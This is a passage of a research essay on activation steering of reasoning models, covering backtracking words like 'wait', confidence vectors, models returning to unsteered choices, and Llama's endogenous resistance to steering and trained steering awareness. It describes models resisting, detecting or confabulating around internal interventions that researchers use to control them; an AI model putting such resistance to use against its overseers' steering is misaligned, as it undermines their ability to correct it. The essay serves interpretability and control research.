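The third trace goes wrong in nearly the same way but ends differently. The user asks about the weather in Quintana Roo, a Mexican state, and the unsteered model calls the weather tool. When steered away from calling tools, the model writes "But wait" and questions whether the tool accepts states. It lists Cancún, Playa del Carmen and Tulum as cities the user might have meant, and concludes that it should inform the user. It then writes "However", notes that the tool's own example includes Yosemite National Park, reasons that the tool may handle regions, and makes the call. The trace is 3.57 times as long as the unsteered one.

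The researchers present this as an example of resistance, and it also meets the definition of a return because the trace moves toward making no call, then ends on the call the model makes without steering. But the move toward the steered action began with "wait", and the recovery began with "However". Counting each "wait" in these three traces as a correction would be wrong all three times.

In the fourth trace, the user asks for an application's name and version, and none of the available functions can supply them. When steered toward calling a function, the model writes that it needs to use a weather function, which isn't among its tools. It then goes through the real list, rejects each function, and returns to its unsteered answer. The return is very brief, and the printed excerpt contains no marker word. A judge could easily have labeled a return this brief "no meaningful difference",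 so the counts above can't give a reliable rate of returns.

The four examples were chosen for illustration, so they don't show how often "wait" leads toward the steered action. Other evidence suggests that backtracking is more than a verbal habit. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) used probes to track what DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b were about to answer. Backtracking appeared almost only in responses where the probes also showed a large shift in the expected answer. On this evidence, backtracking is a reasonable sign that the answer is not settled, but under steering the answer can be moving away from the model's own choice.

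Results on safety decisions are less encouraging. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026) examined segments of reasoning where four models wavered between refusing and complying. It classifies the large majority of those segments as performative, meaning they had little to do with the final decision. Both findings may be right, since the first concerns factual and scientific questions and the second concerns refusals, where the decision is often readable very early. A choice between $5 and a gamble could resemble either case.

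### Answers fixed in advance in ordinary models

In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) looked for the same pattern beyond tool calls, in yes-or-no questions about anachronisms, logic, social behaviour and sport. Their five main models, from the Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 families, are ordinary chat models prompted to reason step by step.

A probe on the activations just before the reasoning predicted the final answer very well on most tasks. For four of the five models, it scored between 0.90 and 1 on everything except logic. On the logic questions, it scored between 0.69 and 0.88 across all five models. Reasoning also helped most on these questions. Gemma 2 9B, for example, went from 65% correct without reasoning to 90% with it. So the answer seems to be determined before the reasoning when the model can produce it without reasoning, and during the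 reasoning when it can't.

Replacing the reasoning with an ellipsis changed at most 20% of answers in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task, but replacing it with subtly wrong reasoning changed over half the answers about anachronisms in every model. Text that argues against an early answer can apparently overturn it, which bears on whether a steered model could ever correct itself after writing "wait".

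They steered the model by adding the difference between its average "yes" and average "no" activations at every generated token. They used only questions that the model had answered correctly, so every flipped answer was wrong and the reasoning behind it had to contain an error. A language model judge then sorted the flawed traces by whether the stated premises were true and whether the conclusion followed from them.

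In some traces, the model made up a false premise and reasoned correctly from it. When asked whether it is plausible that Lionel Messi shot a free throw, a steered model wrote that he is a basketball player and answered yes. Other traces had true premises but a conclusion that didn't follow. One model restated that limes were the cheapest fruit on the stand, then rejected the statement that limes were the cheapest. The remaining traces had both a false premise and a conclusion that didn't follow.

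That last group was larger than the phrase "post-hoc reasoning" suggests. The researchers drew 200 judged traces at random to check the judge's consistency. In the first round of labels, 108 had both a false premise and a conclusion that didn't follow, 47 had only a false premise, and 40 had only a faulty conclusion. The judge labelled the other five sound, which was impossible. Cox and colleagues argue that a coherent defence built on a false premise shows intact reasoning, and I think this is true of the Messi trace. But fewer than a quarter of the flips in this sample had only a false premise, and incoherence became more common as the steering got stronger.

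They have a good answer to the worry that steering merely broke the models. A vector of the same length in an unrelated direction pushed the flip rate toward 50% at most, which is what random guessing gives on a yes-or-no question, while their own vector did consistently better. They concede that they also steered the tokens of the final answer, so the vector may sometimes have forced the answer directly, despite correct reasoning before it. The limes example would fit that explanation.

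In an appendix, they repeated the experiment on one reasoning model, gpt-oss-20b, and had little success. Its flip rate was negligible compared with the unrelated direction, even for anachronisms, where the probe still scored above 0.9. They suggest that reinforcement learning makes the final answer depend more on what the model writes in its trace and less on any early answer.

If that were generally true, reasoning models should resist this kind of steering, but Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B often don't. The explanation may be specific to gpt-oss-20b. It is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its parts, and Esakkiraja and colleagues left it out of their steering experiments because they thought it needed a different technique. Kortukov, Komorowski and colleagues (2026) steered it on six behaviours in *Predicting Future Behaviors in Reasoning Models Enables Better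 Steering*. The vector worked well on three of them, but on the other three, which included refusal and wealth seeking, it broke nearly all the output. So the low flip rate in the appendix could mean that the model's reasoning overcame the vector's effect, or that the vector never steered the model properly in the first place.

### What separates a defended choice from one the model undoes

Stronger steering flips the choice more often in some cases. As Esakkiraja and colleagues raised the steering strength from 4 to 8 to 12, the flip rate toward calls for Qwen3-4B on When2Call rose from 16% to 38% to 62%. But when they steered GLM-Z1-9B away from calls on the same benchmark, the flip rate stayed at 10%, 9% and 11%. We don't know how strength affects the reasoning, because the judges saw only responses at the highest setting. Weaker steering may leave more traces in which a sound objection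 overrides the steered choice, but this is a guess.

The task matters too. GLM-Z1-9B flipped toward calls in 21% of cases on When2Call and 79% on BFCL, but the researchers used higher steering strengths on BFCL, which may explain some of the gap.

Trace length is a better clue. In all eight combinations of model, benchmark and direction, the prompts that flipped had longer unsteered traces on average than those that didn't. For Qwen3-4B on When2Call, they were roughly two and a half times as long in both directions, though in one of the eight combinations the averages were nearly equal, at 716 and 709 tokens. A long unsteered trace probably means the decision was difficult for the model. If so, steering mostly changes choices that were already close, and the model then finds arguments for the steered choice because reasonable ones already existed.

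Work on mixed decisions makes this more believable. Kortukov and colleagues sampled ten answers to each prompt from four reasoning models and called a prompt uncertain if the answers weren't unanimous. Between 23% and 88% of prompts were uncertain, depending on the model and the behaviour. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, most prompts were uncertain in every test. The invented model that gambles in 18 of 20 runs would count as uncertain about 65% of the time (1 − 0.9^10), despite its strong preference. Nobody has compared how often steered traces return on uncertain and unanimous prompts, though a fairly small experiment would be enough.

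The probe's confidence before the reasoning starts is a less reliable guide. It gave the application-name request almost no chance of a tool call, and the model kept to its choice. But on the Pleasanton request, the steered model reasoned its way to not making the call, even though the probe had given it a 99.92% chance.

A fact in the prompt that contradicts the steered option may also help a model recover, but the model doesn't always use it. The application-name trace is consistent with such help, since the model reads the list of tools and finds nothing it could use. But in "Baby Shark" the model noted the same kind of obstacle and called the tool anyway, and the judges found 48 flips toward a call in which the trace acknowledged a constraint and then dismissed it. The fear-prompted model that Tak and colleagues describe similarly acknowledged its own arithmetic and then dismissed it.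 Ou (2026) used a different kind of intervention, which an ordinary steering vector failed to reproduce, and found in *Reasoning Models Confabulate to Defend Injected Beliefs About Their Own Requests* that reasoning models mostly kept to a false belief about their task even when the prompt stated the truth.

No such fact counts against the sure $5. The model can defend it without inventing a parameter or ignoring a missing tool, because "I only play once" is true. I therefore expect a steered preference to produce fluent arguments that a judge would label seamless divergence, with few of the fabrications that made the tool calls easy to diagnose. One test would be to remove this argument by saying in the prompt that the model's choice will apply to 100 separate plays. The sure option then pays $500 in total, and the gamble pays less than that only about 2% of the time. If a fear-steered model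 still wrote about playing once, it would visibly contradict the prompt.

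## What inside the model produces the word "wait"?

Researchers can make a reasoning model write "wait" more or less often by adding a vector to its activations or subtracting it. Four studies partly explain what such vectors represent, and their results suggest three ways a fear vector could lead a model to write "wait" while it considers the sure $5. All four steered backtracking or confidence directly, mostly on puzzles, mathematics and science questions. None steered a preference, so applying their results to steered preferences is an inference.

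### A direction for backtracking

Venhoff and colleagues collected traces on 500 tasks from three models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, with 1.5, 8 and 14 billion parameters. GPT-4o then labelled the passages in which the model backtracked, expressed uncertainty or showed one of four other behaviours. The researchers computed the backtracking vector by averaging the activations over the backtracking passages and subtracting the average over all the traces. They included the token just before each passage because the model computes the passage's first word there.

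This gave one candidate vector for each layer. To choose between them, they estimated how much adding each vector would change the model's prediction of the next token:

change ≈ u · g

Here u is the vector and g is the gradient, which measures how much a small change in each number of the residual stream would affect the prediction. The estimates peaked in the middle layers. For backtracking, the researchers used layer 12 of the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, and layers 17 and 29 of the two Qwen models.

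On 50 new tasks, adding the vector increased backtracking and subtracting it reduced backtracking. A vector for expressing uncertainty worked in the same way. The two vectors pointed in moderately similar directions, perhaps because models often express doubt before changing their approach. Venhoff and colleagues regard them as separate mechanisms, but the similarity is also consistent with a common cause, such as low confidence.

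Their method includes the words of the backtracking passages themselves in the average, so the vector might do little more than make the word "wait" more probable.

### A signal that the base model already carries

Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* by taking activations from 8 to 13 tokens before the backtracking began. This window is usually at the start of the previous sentence, before any "wait" appears. Vectors from this window produced more backtracking than vectors from the backtracking itself.

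They worked with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B and its base model, Llama-3.1-8B. They ran the distilled model's traces through the base model as well, and computed a second vector from the base model's activations at layer 10. Then they added each vector to each model:

| | Added to the distilled model | Added to the base model |
|---|---|---|
| Vector from the distilled model | Much more backtracking | No backtracking |
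| Vector from the base model | Much more backtracking | No backtracking |

The two vectors had a cosine similarity of about 0.74, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. The base model therefore already represents something that tends to come before backtracking, but it doesn't backtrack in response. Fine-tuning on R1's outputs apparently taught the distilled model to backtrack when that representation is active.

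It is unclear what the base model's vector represents. It doesn't directly raise the probability of "wait" or "but" when the researchers project it onto the output vocabulary. Vectors from later layers do, but they are less effective for steering. The base model's vector is also a poor detector of backtracking, because its direction is active across much of the model's ordinary text and the model sometimes backtracks when it is absent. Ward and colleagues suspect that it is one of several signals that combine to trigger backtracking. Their tests of whether it represents uncertainty were inconclusive.

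To check that the effect was specific to their vector, they compared it with five other changes to the activations:

- adding the average activation
- adding random noise
- scaling the activations up
- adding a vector for deductive steps
- adding a vector for restating the problem

Their vector increased "wait" far more than any of these did. But random noise also increased it, and the text seemed to stay coherent while the model backtracked more. Ward, Lin and colleagues describe the effect of noise as slight in a shorter account of the work, and they didn't investigate it further. The effect matters for steered preferences because any steering vector disturbs the activations to some extent.

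The noise result depends on word counts, which become less reliable under steering. Without steering, GPT-4o agreed that 63% of the sentences containing "wait" were backtracking. With the backtracking vector added at a strength of 12, it agreed on only 48%. Ward and colleagues also read flagged sentences and judged about 83% of them to be backtracking. Some of the extra "waits" under noise may therefore not be backtracking.

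### Features that promote or suppress "wait"

If several signals combine to produce "wait", it should be possible to find more of them. Troitskii, Pal and colleagues (2025), in *Internal states before wait modulate reasoning patterns*, searched the same distilled Llama model. They trained a crosscoder, which is a sparse autoencoder fitted to two models at once, on the activations of the distilled model and its base model after layer 15. It broke the activations into 32,768 features. The researchers then looked at points where the distilled model was about to write "wait", and estimated how much each feature j contributed:

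m_j = P(wait) − P(wait with feature j set to zero)

Suppose P(wait) is 0.30 and would fall to 0.22 without the feature. The score is then 0.08, so the feature promotes the word. If P(wait) would instead rise to 0.35, the score is −0.05 and the feature suppresses the word. Troitskii and colleagues kept the 50 features with the highest scores and the 50 with the lowest.

The promoting features were mostly active on "wait" and "But". The suppressing features were more varied. Some were active when the model restarted from an earlier step, expressed uncertainty or concluded. More of the suppressing features than the promoting ones seemed to exist only in the distilled model, although the researchers warn that this classification is imperfect. Training on reasoning may therefore have added signals for moving on as well as signals for reconsidering.

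They then steered with each of the 100 features on a single problem, finding three primes that add up to 100, starting just before the model's first "wait". Turning up a promoting feature often produced only "wait wait wait", and turning it down removed the word. Turning up the suppressing features delayed the next "wait", as expected, but some made the model go back to its initial approach, which is a form of reconsidering.

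A larger test used 100 problems from MATH500, a set of competition mathematics problems. The model had solved 81 of them without steering. The researchers turned up one feature at a time for the first 100 tokens:

| Feature turned up | Problems solved | Change in median length |
|---|---|---|
| 31748, promotes "wait" | 61 | +45% |
| 188, suppresses "wait" | 84 | +28% |
| 744, suppresses "wait" | 81 | +39% |
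| 25929, suppresses "wait" | 79 | +21% |

All four features made the responses longer, including the three that suppress "wait". The model gave 20 fewer correct answers with the one that promotes it, so pushing a model toward "wait" doesn't necessarily help it correct itself. But this is only one promoting feature, and others might reduce accuracy less.

A model can reverse its answer without writing a word like "wait". Cui and Ye (2026), in *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models*, studied Huginn-0125, which, unlike R1-style models, reasons by passing its hidden state through the same layers repeatedly. They gave it multiple-choice questions and read out its preferred answer after each of 30 passes. In 32% of cases, the model held one answer for at least three passes and then switched to another.

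### The same answer, proposed again and again

Reasoning models often write "wait" just after stating an answer and then arrive at the same answer again. *On the Interplay Between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models* (Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues, 2026) measured this in about 9,400 runs of three 32-billion-parameter models: Qwen3, Olmo 3 Think and the R1 distillation of Qwen. The questions covered mathematics, science and general knowledge. The researchers marked every answer proposal, a sentence that states a candidate answer and after which the model could stop.

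Depending on the model, 84% to 89% of runs contained only one distinct answer, which the model proposed 4.7 to 8.6 times on average. The next word was "wait", "but" or something similar after 52% to 62% of the earlier proposals, compared with less than 2% of the final ones.

Most of these "waits" are therefore double-checks. *Oops, Wait* (2026) similarly distinguishes a "wait" that comes before the answer's probability jumps from one that comes after, when the model is only verifying the answer. These double-checks may also explain an apparent conflict with Boppana and colleagues, who found backtracking almost only in responses where the expected answer shifted a lot. A count of every "wait" after a proposal includes many routine checks that a stricter definition would leave out.

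Cheng and colleagues suspected that a model stops once it is confident enough. To measure confidence, they interrupted the trace after each proposal and added the words "My confidence in this answer, on a scale from 0 to 9, is". They then averaged the ten digits, weighted by the model's probability for each:

stated confidence = 0·P(0) + 1·P(1) + … + 9·P(9)

They split the proposals at the median confidence and built a confidence vector by subtracting the average activation for the low-confidence proposals from the average for the high-confidence ones. They built a commitment vector by subtracting the average activation at earlier proposals from the average at final ones.

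The confidence vector controlled backtracking about as well as the commitment vector did, although the researchers hadn't used any backtracking labels to build it. The reverse didn't hold, since the commitment vector barely changed stated confidence. The two vectors were also nearly unrelated, with an average cosine similarity of 0.03. These are the effects of the confidence vector:

| | Qwen3 32B | Olmo 3 32B | R1 distillation, 32B |
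|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of a backtracking word, confidence lowered | +0.42 | +0.36 | +0.40 |
| Probability of a backtracking word, confidence raised | −0.22 | −0.22 | −0.34 |
| Further proposals, confidence lowered | +4.9 | +6.0 | +3.3 |
| Further proposals, confidence raised | −2.0 | −6.2 | −4.4 |
| Remaining tokens, confidence lowered | +2,183 | +3,472 | +1,877 |
| Remaining tokens, confidence raised | −618 | −1,906 | −1,446 |

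For the probabilities, the researchers steered only the last token of a proposal, using a vector with the norm of a typical activation at that layer. For the other rows, they steered every token after an earlier proposal more weakly, at strengths that left accuracy almost unchanged. When they doubled the strength for lowering Qwen3's confidence, the traces grew by almost 20,000 tokens and accuracy fell by 41 percentage points.

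Confidence tends to rise toward the end of a trace, so the vector might reflect how far the trace has progressed rather than confidence. A vector rebuilt from high- and low-confidence proposals at similar positions kept 89% of the original's effect on backtracking.

The additional backtracking rarely changed the answer. Cheng and colleagues looked at wrong proposals on questions where the model had reached the right answer at some point. The R1 distillation ended on the wrong answer it had just proposed in 72% of continuations without steering and 70% with its confidence lowered. The figure fell from 77% to 73% for Qwen3 and from 80% to 73% for Olmo 3. A preference vector that only lowered confidence might therefore make a model write "wait" much more often but rarely lead it back to the right answer.

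Steering can also make a signal look more important than it is in normal use. In unsteered traces from Qwen3 and Olmo 3, activations lay further along the confidence direction at final proposals than at earlier ones. The R1 distillation showed no such relationship, although the direction tracked the probability of a backtracking word in all three models. The unsteered models also sometimes gave up and settled on an answer without sounding confident, so high confidence isn't the only reason a model stops.

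### Three ways a preference vector could cause "wait"

A vector for fear or caution could lead to "wait" by disturbing the activations as noise does, by lowering the model's confidence, or by making the model write odd text to which it then reacts. The three explanations predict different things:

| Cause | If the researchers reverse the vector | Where "wait" appears | If the model reads the same text without the vector |
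|---|---|---|---|
| Disturbance | Still more "wait" than without steering | Anywhere in the trace | Little or no extra "wait" |
| Lowered confidence | Less "wait" | Mostly after answer proposals | Little extra "wait", unless the text sounds unsure |
| Odd text | More "wait" only if the reversed vector also produces odd text | Just after the odd passage | About as much extra "wait" |

Any comparison also needs the rate of "wait" in unsteered traces.

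The most direct support for disturbance as the cause is the noise result from Ward and colleagues, which comes from a model distilled from R1. If disturbance is the cause, a random vector of the same length should produce as many "waits" as a fear vector. We also couldn't infer from the "waits" whether the model objects to the $5, because they would appear even if the vector pushed it toward the gamble it already prefers.

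The tool-calling experiments of Esakkiraja and colleagues fit this explanation less well. In the When2Call cases where steering didn't change Qwen3-4B's action, steering away from a tool call lengthened the traces, but steering toward one didn't. If steering only disturbed the model, both directions should have lengthened them. However, the two directions were tested on different prompts, and a longer trace doesn't always contain more "waits".

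**Lowered confidence.** Cheng and colleagues provide the best evidence here. Adding their vector and subtracting it had opposite effects on backtracking, which would not be expected from noise. *ReflCtrl* (2025) gives some independent support. In its experiments, activations along a direction for reflection predicted whether a model's answer was correct better than a larger set of activations did. The authors take this to mean that uncertainty triggers reflection, but predicting correctness is only indirect evidence of that.

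One way a preference vector could lower confidence is by pointing partly against the confidence direction, which seems plausible for fear. Even a small overlap could matter. If a fear vector has a cosine similarity of −0.1 with the confidence direction, adding it at the length of a typical activation also lowers confidence at a strength of 0.1, the strength that lengthened the R1 distillation's traces by 1,877 tokens. This calculation assumes that the rest of the fear vector has no effect on trace length, which is unlikely. The cosine similarity between two random directions in a stream of 5,000 numbers typically has a magnitude of only about 0.014, so adding random noise would hardly affect confidence in this way.

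The vector might instead leave the model's general confidence unchanged and push it to propose an option that its other computations don't support. The model would then be unsure about the $5 in particular, so "wait" should be more common after "I'll take the $5" than after "I'll take the gamble", and much more likely to lead to a return. None of the four studies can show this, because none pushed the model toward one option over another. Asking for a confidence rating after each proposal, as Cheng and colleagues did, would be a simple way to test this in a steered model.

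One possible explanation is that the vector changes what the model writes, and the model reacts to the odd text as it would to any other strange passage. Models can react this way. *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025) inserted errors into the reasoning of models with between 7 and 671 billion parameters. Every model corrected some of the errors, and even some ordinary chat models did so with phrases such as "Wait a minute". But *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) also describes models that silently bypass an inserted error or carry it through to a wrong answer.

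Cheng and colleagues found that a single unsure sentence can trigger backtracking. They replaced final proposals, where the model had been about to stop, with hedged sentences giving the same answer, such as "Perhaps the answer is X". The probability of a backtracking word rose from about 5% to 35% in Olmo 3, from 5% to 37% in Qwen3, and from 14% to 46% in the R1 distillation. In Qwen3, a neutral replacement also raised the probability by about 10 percentage points, so some of the effect may come from the edit itself rather than the hedging.

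Replacing an earlier proposal with a confident sentence hardly changed the probability of backtracking in Qwen3 and Olmo 3, and lowered it by only 6 points in the R1 distillation. Raising confidence through the activations lowered that probability by 48 to 71 points at the same places.

This makes odd text and lowered confidence hard to separate. A fear vector could make the model write a hesitant sentence. That sentence could then lower the model's confidence and lead it to write "wait". The clearest test is prefilling, where researchers place the steered text in an unsteered model's trace and let that model continue.

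Stronger steering probably makes the text odder. When the fear-steered Qwen3-8B wrote "I'm shaking" about a money question, it had an obviously strange remark to correct. A weaker vector might produce only "The $5 is safe, so I should take it", which is neither strange nor hesitant and gives the model much less to react to.

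## How can a model recover while the steering is still on?

When researchers steer a model throughout its output, the vector stays on after the model writes "wait". In the invented example of backtracking, the fear vector pushes toward the sure $5 while the model writes "I should take it", and pushes just as hard while the model notes that the gamble is worth twice as much, so it is puzzling that the model ever writes the second sentence.

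Part of the answer is that only the push is constant, while the text that the model can draw on keeps growing. A rough way to write this uses log-odds, the logarithm of one option's probability divided by the other's:

log-odds of the gamble = a − s + c

Here a is the model's unsteered leaning, s is the push from the vector, and c is the effect of the text already in the trace. A model that gambles in 18 of 20 unsteered runs has a = ln 9 ≈ 2.2. If the vector pushes against gambling with s = 3, a value invented for this example, the chance of gambling falls from 90% to 31%. If the trace then works out the expected values and this adds c = 2, the chance rises to 77% with the vector still at full strength. If the trace instead says "I only play once" and this makes c = −1, the chance falls to 14%.

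The equation is too simple because it ignores the vector's effect on which sentences the model writes. Still, a model can recover while the vector stays equally strong if it writes enough text that counteracts the vector's effect. The best evidence on how often this happens comes from models that write no reasoning trace.

### Restarts under constant steering

In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues gave five chat models 38 everyday questions, such as how to add two fractions or fold a fitted sheet. For each response, they chose a sparse autoencoder feature unrelated to the question and added its direction to the model's activations at every generated token. They tuned the steering strength for each feature so that the model's first attempt scored about 30 out of 100 on average. Claude 4.5 Haiku split each response into separate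 attempts wherever the steered model openly started over, and scored each attempt.

In the paper's main example, Llama-3.3-70B had to explain how to calculate probability while being steered with a feature for human body positions. The model told the reader to stand with feet together, lean forward and count every "zap" they felt. Then it wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and gave a mostly sound explanation. The judge scored the first attempt 0 and the second 75. The second attempt still brought in Snell's law, a law of optics, so the steering evidently still had some effect.

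McKenzie and colleagues call this behaviour endogenous steering resistance. They count a response if the model openly restarts and its last attempt scores higher than its first. Llama-3.3-70B restarted in 7.4% of 4,877 steered responses and improved in 3.8%, so about half of its restarts led to a higher score. The other four models, an 8-billion-parameter Llama and three Gemma 2 models, restarted in at most 1.2% of responses. The researchers can't tell whether size, architecture or training explains the gap.

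A success rate of one half doesn't alone show that restarting improves the answer. If a second attempt were just another draw from the same steered model, it would beat the first about half the time, ignoring ties. Restarts probably also tend to follow bad first attempts, which are easy to beat.

The restarts came from the steering, since the models produced none in 7,892 unsteered responses. Reasoning models also restart without steering, so one restart in a steered trace is weak evidence of the vector's effect.

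Restarts were most common at intermediate strengths, slightly below the tuned level. Weak steering leaves nothing to correct, and very strong steering makes the text too repetitive for the model to correct. However, the peak is poorly measured because the test used the same strength for every feature, and the highest restart rate was only six of about 226 responses (2.7%).

The reversion that Goodfire saw in DeepSeek-R1 came only at strengths above those that had worked, so it may well be a separate effect.

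The Llama result doesn't depend on sparse autoencoders. McKenzie and colleagues also built steering vectors from the model's activations on random Wikipedia article titles, and 3.6% of 278 responses restarted and improved. This is the closest thing to a replication, but the same team ran it on the same model. No independent group seems to have published a replication, and nobody seems to have run the protocol on a reasoning model.

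The rates also leave out silent recoveries, in which a response drifts back to the question without an explicit correction. The researchers tried a second judge that looked for gradual shifts, but its scores were too high. A human rater gave an average of 3.3 out of 10 to responses that the judge scored 8 or more, so the researchers didn't use it for their figures.

### Reading the text is enough to trigger a restart

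Prefilling can show whether odd text alone makes a model start over, and McKenzie and colleagues used it on Llama-3.3-70B. They took the openings of steered, off-topic responses, placed them at the start of a new response, and let the model continue with no steering:

| Off-topic opening | Responses | Restarted | Share of restarts that improved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 characters, then no steering | 200 | 7.0% | About 95% |
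| 1,100 characters, then no steering | 192 | 13.5% | About 95% |
| 1,500 characters, then no steering | 177 | 11.3% | About 95% |
| 2,000 characters, then no steering | 109 | 11.9% | About 95% |
| Steered throughout, same questions | – | 2–3% | About 50% |

The unsteered model restarted about 73 times in 678 responses, or 11%. It had no vector to detect, so the off-topic text must have been enough to cause these restarts. Neither disturbance nor a direct effect on confidence is needed to explain them.

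The vector even seems to hinder recovery, since the steered model restarted less often on the same questions. That comparison is limited, however, because the researchers kept only an overall range for the steered runs, without counts for each length. The range is also below the main experiment's 7.4% because they needed long off-topic openings, which excluded questions where the model had corrected itself early.

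The difference in success is harder to dismiss, since almost every restart led to a better answer without the vector and only half did with it. To recover, the model has to notice the error, meaning only that it starts over after reading the text, and then write a better answer despite the steering. Llama-3.3-70B could notice errors with or without steering, but steering made its corrections much less reliable.

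Even so, the model did not reliably notice the problem. Nearly nine in ten unsteered continuations contained no explicit restart, although some may have returned to the question without one.

The same design would work on reasoning models. *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?* (2025) placed unhelpful thoughts at the start of the trace, left the thinking section open so the model could recover, and compared its performance with normal runs. Nobody seems to have done this with text generated by steering a model with a preference vector.

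### Staying on topic afterwards

Once the model has restarted, its new on-topic sentences become part of the context for everything that follows. They might keep the response on topic by themselves, as c does in the equation. To test this, McKenzie and colleagues took 447 episodes in which Llama-3.3-70B had recovered, and compared three kinds of text, all written with the steering on. A judge scored how relevant each was to the question:

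| What the judge scored | Mean score |
|---|---|
| Steered text with nothing placed before it | 8.7 |
| Steered text that continues an on-topic passage from the unsteered model | 30.4 |
| The text that followed the model's own restart | 54.5 |

The on-topic passage was as long as the corrected text in the original episode. It raised the score by 21.7 points, while the natural recovery was 45.8 points above the baseline. Recent on-topic text therefore accounts for about 47% of the recovery (21.7 / 45.8), and something else must explain the rest.

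The researchers suggest a few possible explanations. The model's own correction may influence its later output more than a generic passage would, because the correction identifies the mistake as well as returning to the question. Restarting may activate internal features that help the model stay on topic. Or the model may use the disturbance from steering as information about what to suppress.

Selection could also explain the 54.5. An episode qualified only if its last attempt beat its first, so all 447 were successes. The 54.5 appears to be the average of those successful recoveries, whereas the other two scores average over both good and bad continuations. As a made-up example, suppose half of all continuations after a restart score 55 and half score 10. The average of them all is 32.5, barely above the score for the on-topic passage, but the average of the successes alone is 55. A fair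 comparison would generate new continuations from just after each restart and score every one.

The sampling settings may also have helped. The researchers used a repetition penalty, which makes words less likely once they have appeared. After a long first attempt about body positions, the penalty would make the model less likely to keep writing about them. It would not have helped in this way with the on-topic passage, because no off-topic attempt came before it. If the penalty was on in this test, it would have favoured the natural recoveries.

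Both problems make on-topic text seem to explain less than it does, so the share it explains is probably above 47%. The case for a separate ability to resist the vector is therefore weaker than the 2.1-fold difference in improvement suggests.

### More restarts, but not better ones

A prompt can make restarts far more common without making each one more likely to succeed. When McKenzie and colleagues told Llama-3.3-70B to stop and get back on track if it noticed itself going off-topic, restarts rose from 7.4% to 31.7% of responses. Improved responses rose from 3.8% to 14.8%, so about half of restarts succeeded both without the prompt (3.8 / 7.4 ≈ 51%) and with it (14.8 / 31.7 ≈ 47%). These results are for the wording that worked best on average across models, out of six tried. All six helped this model, including one that named the steered feature and told the model to ignore it.

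The instruction may work by making the model watch for errors, or just by making phrases such as "let me start over" more likely. The flat success rate is consistent with both explanations. When the steering changes a preference, an instruction to stay on topic also gives the model no reason to reject the $5, because taking the $5 is on topic.

Training had a similar effect. McKenzie and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on artificial examples of a response going off topic, followed by an admission of the mistake and a proper answer. They trained only on the admission and the answer, so that the model wouldn't learn to go off topic. Restarts became more frequent as the share of these examples grew, but the success rate per restart stayed flat. On their project page, they report that the rate of improved responses rose from 0.4% to 18.3%. In the paper, they attribute this increase entirely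 to the extra attempts.

This is relevant to the models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, which also learned to backtrack by imitating text. They might question themselves often and still be poor at overcoming a steering vector. The confidence experiments of Cheng and colleagues are consistent with this, since the extra backtracking they caused seldom corrected a wrong answer. But the Llama result comes from one small model and one training recipe, and the researchers never trained the model with steering on, which might have taught it to resist.

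They also looked for features that contribute to restarts. They shuffled the model's unsteered answers among the 38 questions and found 26 features whose activity differed between matching and mismatched pairs. Setting all 26 to zero during steering cut the rate of restarts from 7.4% to 5.5% and the rate of improved responses from 3.8% to 2.8%, while zeroing random features with similar activity caused no drop. So these features contribute to restarts, much as the direction found by Ward and colleagues contributes to backtracking in a distilled model, but about three-quarters of the restarts still occurred without them.

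The features also do not form a simple detector of off-topic text. About half were as active on relevant text as on off-topic text, or more so. On 20 new questions, zeroing only the features that were more active on relevant text reduced the number of improved responses at least as much as zeroing those that were more active on off-topic text.

The evidence from the new questions is weak. The paper reports a reduction of 30% to 45%, but setting all 26 features to zero lowered the rate from 5.0% to 3.8%, a 24% reduction. That is a drop from about 12 responses to 9, which could easily be chance.

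A model that detects the vector directly, instead of by reading its own text, can also notice the steering without resisting it. In *Steering Awareness*, Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025) fine-tuned seven models to report whether someone had added a concept vector to their activations and to name the concept. For one of them, Alibaba's reasoning model QwQ-32B, the detection rate on concepts outside the training set rose from 5.8% to 94.8%, with no false alarms on clean inputs.

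Fonseca Rivera and Africa then steered the trained and original versions of five models toward specific wrong answers on factual questions. In all five, the trained version gave the targeted wrong answer more often, by 4 percentage points for Qwen 2.5 7B and up to 25 for Gemma 2 9B. Part of this increase comes from how they counted, because under strong steering the original models often wrote nonsense, which doesn't count as the targeted answer, while the trained models stayed fluent and gave that answer. They also suspect that the fine-tuning itself made the models less robust.

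QwQ-32B wasn't among the five, so its result shows that a reasoning model can learn to report a vector but doesn't show whether reporting it would help. The 5.8% before training also gives little support to Goodfire's suggestion that reasoning training makes models more aware of their internal state, although a model could react to a disturbance it can't report.

### When a steered preference should return

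A paragraph about leaning forward with crossed arms clearly doesn't answer a question about probability, but "The $5 is safe, so I should take it" does answer the question about the gamble.

McKenzie and colleagues steered toward topics that are easy to recognise as out of place. Where features had labels, they discarded those rated below the median for concreteness, such as one for diplomatically rejecting a request, because "models struggle to recognize abstract steering as abnormal". A preference for safety is much more like the discarded features than like body positions. The 7.4% rate therefore comes from conditions that favoured restarts, and there is no reason to expect the same rate from a fear vector.

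What follows is inference, since no one has tested it. For a steered trace to return, it must first move toward the steered option, the model must then reconsider that option, and the reconsideration must hold up while the vector is still on:

P(return) = P(moves toward the $5) × P(reconsiders it, given that it moved) × P(ends on the gamble, given that it reconsidered)

If any of the three terms is close to zero, returns will be rare. The Llama results suggest that the visible text largely determines the second term and that the vector reduces the third.

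Stating a standard in the prompt should raise the middle term. If the prompt asks for the option that pays more on average, then "I'll take the $5" is an error, much like the paragraph about body positions, and one line of arithmetic is enough to show it. Without that instruction, the model can only rely on its habit of calculating expected value. That habit seems to persist under moderate steering, since Qwen3-4B still responded to the amounts under a fear vector in the lottery tests of Tak and colleagues. But the model then has to weigh the result against other reasonable considerations, such as not wanting to leave with nothing.

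| Situation | What the steered choice conflicts with | Expected returns |
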